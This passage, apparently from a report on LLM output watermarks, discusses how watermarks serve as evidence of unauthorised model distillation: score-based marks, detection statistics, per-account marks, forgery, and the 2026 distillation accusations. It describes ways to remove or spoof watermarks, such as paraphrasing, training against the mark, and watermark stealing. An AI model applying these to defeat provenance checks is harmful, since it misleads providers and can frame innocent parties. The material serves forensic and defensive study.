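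The mark remained detectable after each of three countermeasures: removing the text around every equals sign, paraphrasing the traces, and using a distillation method designed to remove token-level watermarks. All three also lowered the student's accuracy, and paraphrasing made the mark easier to detect. But the distiller in these tests doesn't know what the planted text looks like, and one who recognised it could delete it with little harm to the rest of the trace. The countermeasures were also applied only to the traces or the distillation itself, so the tests don't show whether the association would survive later training on other data.

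### Marking a student through scores alone

A distiller can have the teacher score the student's own answers during reinforcement learning. A text watermark can't pass into this student because its training includes none of the teacher's text. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li et al., 2026) puts the watermark in the scores instead.

The provider first chooses a few features that have two acceptable forms, such as single or double quotation marks, or "So" and "Therefore" before a conclusion. Other features concern the method of solution, for example whether a program solves a problem from the top down or from the bottom up. The provider secretly prefers one form of each feature. It then scores an answer in three steps:

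1. Give the answer an ordinary score from 0 to 100.
2. If the score is at least 60, check which form of the chosen feature the answer uses.
3. Add 5 points for the preferred form or subtract 5 for the other, and keep the result between 0 and 100.

If the provider prefers "So", an answer that would ordinarily score 80 gets 85 with "So" and 75 with "Therefore". The adjustment can't change which of two answers ranks higher if their ordinary scores differ by more than 10 points, so the student still learns mainly from answer quality. Over many rounds, the small bonus also teaches it the provider's preferred forms.

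Li and colleagues compared each marked student with one that had trained on ordinary scores. With a single feature, the marked student used the preferred form 6 to 65 percentage points more often. With four features at once, the difference was 8 to 15 points across nine combinations of student and scoring model. The marked students solved about as many problems as the unmarked ones.

To decide whether a student is marked, the provider compares its preferences with those of $M$ reference models that never received marked scores. If $b$ of them show the secret pattern at least as strongly as the suspect, then

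$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+M}.$$

All eight marked students scored above every reference model, which gave each a p-value of 1/101, just under 1%. None of 40 unmarked models from other families crossed the threshold. With 100 reference models, this test can't produce a smaller p-value, however strong the mark is. A p-value of $10^{-5}$ would require about 100,000 reference models, so the method can't provide evidence as strong as that from a text watermark with a well-calibrated test.

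The mark also affects honest customers who use the model for grading. Two equally good answers can get scores 10 points apart because of a quotation mark, which matters if a developer uses the scores to rank job applicants' code. A customer could discover this by submitting the same answer in both forms.

Unlike the other two designs, this one comes with tests of whether the marks survive further training. After more reinforcement learning with unmarked scores, the single-feature marks in Llama students stayed close to their original strength. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened presentation habits, such as using quotation marks, but didn't erase them. Preferences for a solution method hardly changed after 1,024 training steps, perhaps because general training data puts little pressure on a student to solve problems differently.

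Training designed to remove the mark worked better. In the largest student, the difference from an unmarked student fell from about 15 points to 7 after fine-tuning on a balanced mix of both forms, and to 1.8 after reinforcement learning against the mark. If the detection score fell in proportion, the student would still be above the threshold after fine-tuning but probably below it after reinforcement learning. To train this way, a distiller would presumably need to know which features the provider had chosen.

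## What would a detected watermark prove?

A positive watermark test means that a text or model contains a pattern that would rarely arise by chance. Someone who alleges unauthorised distillation is claiming that a particular party took the provider's outputs without permission and trained a model on them. A watermark can support part of that claim, but the rest needs other evidence, such as account records.

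### From a pattern to an accusation

A provider might find its watermark in conversations leaked from a distiller's servers or in a suspect model. It could test leaked conversations directly. More often it has only the suspect model, so it must look for the faint trace that a student model inherits from watermarked training data. The table lists what the provider has to establish in each case, and with what evidence.

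| Claim | Evidence for leaked conversations | Evidence for a suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern is present | A test of the text with the secret key | A test of many thousands of tokens of the model's replies |
| It came from the provider's model | Matching entries in the provider's logs, or other signs that nobody forged the mark | Controls that rule out the model's natural wording and errors in the test |
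| This party had the text or built the model | A reliable account of where the file came from | A record of who runs the model and which version the tester queried |
| The party took the text from the provider's service | Account, payment and network records | Account, payment and network records |
| It had no permission | The terms it accepted, or a ban on access from its country | The terms it accepted, or a ban on access from its country |
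| It trained a model on the text | Training code, internal documents or witnesses | The inherited pattern |

A leaked file doesn't show that anyone trained on it, since a company might store a rival's answers just to compare products. If a watermark detected in a suspect model passes the controls, it shows that the model was trained on marked text, but not how the developer got that text.

For a leaked file, the provider's logs may be better evidence than the watermark of where the text came from. The provider can search them for the same conversations, and an exact match also gives the account and the time of each request. The watermark helps mainly when the provider has deleted its logs, or when someone has edited the text enough to defeat an exact search but not enough to remove the watermark.

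### Innocent ways to acquire marked text

Claude's watermark contains nothing that identifies a customer, so a match can't single out one Claude user. A match can also occur in text from someone who has never used Claude. *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a quotation can carry the mark into another document. As people publish Claude's answers, translations and summaries, any developer that collects web pages will collect marked text too.

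A tiny p-value doesn't rule out the possibility that the student picked up the watermark from public web pages. Sander and colleagues found that a student can show a detectable trace even if only 1% of its training text was watermarked. They tested fine-tuning, and a trace from web pages might be fainter. But the p-value only measures how sure the provider can be that a trace exists, and with enough tokens, even a very weak trace produces a tiny p-value. To argue that a developer used its API, the provider would have to show that the trace is stronger than in comparable models trained on the public web. It could also look for the trace in material that rarely appears online, such as long coding sessions.

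A developer can also acquire Claude's outputs in an innocent-looking way, by buying them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on Claude conversations it had bought from data vendors. The vendors had got them from intermediaries that logged and sold their users' exchanges with Claude. A watermark test on the resulting model could correctly show that it had learned from Claude, but the buyer might never have opened an account or accepted Anthropic's terms.

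A developer might not know which model wrote the text it trains on. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. A company that had Moonshot's permission to train on Kimi's answers could have trained on Claude's without knowing it.

A watermark might also pass from one student model to the next. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post claim that Kimi K2.5 and other models generated early training data for Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines. If Kimi had inherited a watermark from a third company, Inkling might have inherited a weaker one from Kimi. None of the experiments on inherited watermarks described so far tested a second generation of students, so it is unclear how much of the watermark would remain.

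### Testing a thousand suspects

If a provider tests 1,000 suspects at a threshold of $10^{-5}$, and none of them trained on its outputs, the probability of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{1000} \approx 0.00995,$$

or about 1%. Quoting "1 in 100,000" for the best match would therefore overstate the evidence a thousandfold.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the risk for the whole search at $10^{-5}$, the provider accepts a match only if its p-value is below $10^{-8}$. This raises the required $z$ from 4.26 to 5.61. For a student that picks green tokens 51% of the time, the provider then needs about 79,000 scored tokens instead of 45,000.

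Correcting for multiple tests is practical, but the provider has to count every test. Testing fifty models, in four versions each, on five kinds of text already takes 1,000 tests. Trying new prompts after a disappointing result adds more.

Some methods can't meet such a strict threshold. Li and colleagues hid a mark in a model's scores and tested for it using 100 reference models. Even at the strictest level their test allows, a search of 1,000 unmarked models would produce about ten false matches.

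Tests of leaked text can produce even more false positives. Testing ten million unmarked conversations one at a time, with a false-positive rate of $10^{-5}$, would flag about 100 of them. Testing the whole file once is better, and it also combines the weak evidence from many short answers.

The probability that a suspect is innocent depends on how common distillation is, not just on the p-value. Suppose one of the 1,000 suspects did train on marked text, and the test would catch it 90% of the time. At a threshold of $10^{-5}$, the provider can expect 0.9 true matches and 0.01 false ones, so about 99% of matches would be true. If the p-values are right, a chance match is therefore less of a worry than a true match with another explanation, since the suspect could have got the marked text from web pages, purchases or relayed answers.

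### Control keys and older models

The p-values may be wrong, because a model's natural wording can agree with one key more than with another. A provider can check for this by scoring the same replies with control keys, for example 10,000 of them, that it has never used to mark anything. No student can have trained on text marked with these keys, so nearly all their $z$-scores should lie between −4 and 4. A score of 6 from the real key would then stand out, unless several control keys also gave 6, which would mean that the usual formula overstates the evidence.

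The provider can also calculate a p-value from the real key's rank among the control keys, as Li and colleagues did with reference models. A p-value of $10^{-5}$ requires 99,999 control keys. Testing that many keys takes more computation but no more queries, since the provider rescores replies it already has.

Control keys do not, however, catch a serious error that Sander and colleagues had to guard against, in which a suspect model repeats marked phrases from the provider's own prompts. Those phrases carry only the provider's mark, so the model's replies will look normal under every control key and the false match will seem especially convincing.

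Running the same test on a model trained before the watermark existed would reveal a false positive. That model can't have inherited the watermark, so if it also tests positive on the same prompts, the test is faulty. The best choice is an earlier model from the suspect model's developer, because it is likely to share many of the suspect's output patterns.

In a test for Claude's watermark, a model that finished training before August 2026 would be a suitable control. Anthropic's list of marked models now includes older ones, but it doesn't give the date when marking began for each model. An outside expert would need those dates to decide which of a distiller's models could have inherited the mark.

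Older models don't help with the problem of marked web pages, because they were trained when the web had fewer of them. To address this problem, the provider needs recent models whose developers can document that they never collected Claude's answers directly.

### Marks that identify an account

A multi-bit watermark encodes a message in the text, such as an account number, so it can distinguish between customers. The simplest kind gives each account its own key. To trace a text, the detector tries every key and picks the one with the highest score. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a test with 1,000 simulated users who each generated 100 texts. The method produced no false accusations, but it identified fewer authors as the number of possible users grew, because testing more keys requires a stricter threshold.

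A longer text can make up for the stricter threshold needed when testing many keys. Suppose 60% of the tokens in a marked text are green. With one key, the detector needs about 455 tokens to reach a p-value of $10^{-5}$. With ten million accounts, each with its own key, the corrected threshold is $10^{-12}$, and the detector needs about 1,240 tokens. It must also score the text ten million times.

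Writing the account number in binary avoids that search. Ten million accounts need 24 bits, and in a basic design each token carries evidence about one bit. With the same 60% signal, the detector needs about 200 tokens per bit, or about 4,900 in all, for a 95% chance of reading all 24 bits correctly.

*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) uses every token to encode all the bits of a message together. As the model writes, the encoder gives more weight to the bits that have the least support so far. The method recovered messages of up to 64 bits more accurately than eight earlier methods. It also gives a confidence score for each bit, which matters in an investigation because one misread bit can point to the wrong customer.

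Distillers who use several accounts can corrupt the watermark's message by mixing the accounts' answers. If they mix answers from accounts 0110 and 0011, the detector reads the first and third bits correctly because they agree. The second and fourth bits conflict, so the detector may read 0111 or 0010, either of which could belong to an innocent customer.

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) counters this with fingerprinting codes, which are longer account numbers chosen so that a mixture can still be traced to at least one of the accounts that contributed to it. Their length grows with the logarithm of the number of users, so going from a thousand users to a million at most about doubles it. Tracing is slower because the provider has to compare the recovered code with every user's code.

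The codes also work only against a limited number of colluding accounts. In a design by Gábor Tardos, the code's length grows with the square of that number. Recent distillation campaigns used thousands of accounts, so a code that could withstand them all would be too long for practical use.

Separate keys would also make it harder to test a suspect model. Suppose a student had trained on equal amounts of text from 24,000 accounts, the total in Anthropic's February accusations, and each account had its own key. Each key would have marked only 1/24,000 of the training data, so detecting one account's key would take about 576 million times as many tokens as detecting a shared key. Even if the provider knew all the accounts and combined their evidence, it would need about 24,000 times as many tokens as with a shared key, or roughly a billion for the 51% student.

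Account marks are more useful for tracing leaked text, especially resold logs, where they could show which customer or proxy service the text came from. They are less useful against fraudulent accounts, because even a fully recovered account number leads only to an account that someone opened under a false name.

Watermarks that hide an account number would also reduce every customer's privacy. The number stays in text that someone pastes into an anonymous complaint or sends to a journalist. The provider could then identify the author, and so could a government that forced the provider to run the detector. Anthropic would have to withdraw its promise that nobody can trace its watermark to a customer.

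A less intrusive mark could encode only the month the model generated the text. Seven bits can distinguish 128 months, which is more than ten years. The provider could then check whether leaked text fits the period of an alleged campaign without learning who requested it.

### Forged watermarks

An accused company can argue that somebody else planted the watermark. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that an attacker can learn roughly how a watermark works by querying the marked model, without having the key. The attacker can then spoof the watermark by writing new text that passes the detector, or remove it from the model's real output. Both attacks worked against leading schemes for under $50, with an average success rate above 80%.

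Their paper came out before Google published SynthID-Text, so it leaves open how easily someone could forge the marks in Gemini or Claude. These marks depend on more of the preceding text than many green lists do, which should make them harder for a forger to learn but also makes them harder for a student to inherit. A watermark that students inherit easily is probably also easier to forge, because a student that has inherited it already writes text that carries the provider's mark.

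The possibility of spoofing weakens the evidence from a leaked file more than the evidence from a suspect model. Someone could frame a company with a file of forged conversations, and the provider could make such a file without forgery by running its own model. To frame a company through its model, someone would have to get a lot of marked text into its training data. This wouldn't require forgery either, because anyone with an account can generate real marked text and post it online.

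A provider could also cheat, or fool itself, when choosing the key. If it tried 100,000 keys on a random text, it would expect one of them to give a p-value below $10^{-5}$. It could then claim to have used that key all along.

Independent custody of the key would prevent this. Before using a key, the provider would deposit it with a third party or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that commits it to that key without revealing it. The third party would then:

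1. Fix the prompts, the number of tests and the threshold in advance.
2. Query the suspect model itself, or run a copy of its weights.
3. Test the control keys and the control models in the same way.
4. Report every result, including the negative ones.

*CredID* (2024) proposes such a system for multi-bit watermarks, in which a trusted third party and the model companies verify a watermark together. These arrangements would answer the charge that the provider faked the match. But they wouldn't stop an outsider from forging watermarked text by querying the API, so a leaked file would still need corroboration from logs or from whoever leaked it.

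### The evidence behind the 2026 accusations

Anthropic's accusations in February and September relied on other evidence. In February, Anthropic said it had identified the three laboratories through IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases with help from industry partners who had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign also fitted the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

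Such records help show who made the requests, which a watermark with a shared key cannot do. The requests can also show what the answers were for. According to the September report, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to monitor training runs, and Zhipu used it to grade training data. A text watermark would miss much of this, because a grade contains hardly any text to mark.

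This evidence also has weaknesses. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, since several companies rely on the same proxy services. Linking an account to a proxy therefore doesn't show which company sent a particular request. The records are also private, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic's reading of them.

The distillation section of Anthropic's September report doesn't mention watermarks, and they couldn't have helped much. All the campaigns for which it gives dated totals ran between March and July 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude's watermark, so a student model trained only on those exchanges can't have inherited it.

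In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI also accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), lists the models that each company allegedly used. For example, it says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5.

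In the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies don't explain how they matched each student to its teachers, and parts of their lists of teachers are puzzling. The models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 include GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, months after the first R1. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published, so anyone can run it without an OpenAI account.

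The agencies recommend detecting campaigns with signals similar to Anthropic's. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and coordinated behaviour across accounts. These signals can justify an investigation, but some also fit an honest company that runs automated agents day and night.

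The advisory also recommends a form of perturbation, in which providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, for example by varying the style or reaching a correct answer by different reasoning. Help Net Security adds that providers can do this without notifying the operators, but should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model. The agencies warn that the Chinese companies have systems for detecting such countermeasures.

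One clear advantage of a watermark over all these records is that independent experts could repeat the test. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a third party with the key could download a suspect model, run the controls and publish the results without seeing any customer's data.

### What a court could do with a match

No court, regulator or company seems to have publicly relied on a text watermark to prove distillation. The clearest known case relied on testimony. According to OpenAI, as reported in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. His admission covered both the source of the text and its use in training, which a provider would otherwise have to prove separately.

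The closest court cases involve visible watermarks. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, whose image generator sometimes produced distorted copies of Getty's logo. In April 2026, an American court allowed Getty's trademark claims to proceed, partly because of these images, according to Mondaq's *Trademark Law Meets Generative AI*. An English court was stricter in November 2025. Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI* says that the court found only a few old instances of infringement, and that such claims need evidence tied to particular versions of a model.

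A statistical watermark couldn't support the same trademark claim, because customers can't see it and so can't mistake it for a brand. But the demand for evidence about particular versions would still apply. A developer may update the model behind an API at any time, so the provider should record the date of every test and the model version tested.

A watermark seems better suited to supporting a breach-of-contract claim. Providers' terms restrict the use of outputs to train competing models, and an inherited watermark could help show that someone used them this way. The provider would still have to prove that the defendant had accepted those terms, which is difficult if the defendant bought its data from a reseller.

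Copyright is less promising because American law requires a human author, so a provider may own no copyright in its model's answers. Anthropic also states that the watermark has no bearing on who owns a text.

A court might still hold a company responsible for material it obtained through someone else. Mondaq's *Intelligence Piracy* describes how the start-up ROSS trained a legal search tool on memos bought from a third party, which had drawn on summaries owned by Thomson Reuters to write them. In February 2025, a federal judge ruled that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 of those summaries. ROSS appealed, and the court had heard arguments but not ruled when the article appeared. However, human editors wrote the summaries, so the case helps a model provider only by analogy.

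How a company obtained data may matter more than whether it trained on that data. In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, the judge found that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) reports that a court approved a $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026. If courts took a similar view of model outputs, the strongest claims would concern fake accounts and stolen payment cards or API keys. A watermark is not evidence of any of these.

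The most realistic use of a detected watermark in court may come early in a case. A well-controlled match could make an accusation plausible enough for the case to proceed, as the distorted logos did for Getty in the United States. The court could then order the defendant to hand over its training data, and the provider could test that text directly and compare it with its own logs. The court would need jurisdiction over the defendant, which an American court may not have over a laboratory in China.

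An article in Just Security argues that the United States should use its existing legal powers in stages against Chinese distillation. Tom's Hardware reported in September that nobody had formally proposed sanctions. A government could impose them on the basis of secret intelligence, but an independent watermark test would give its allies evidence they could check.
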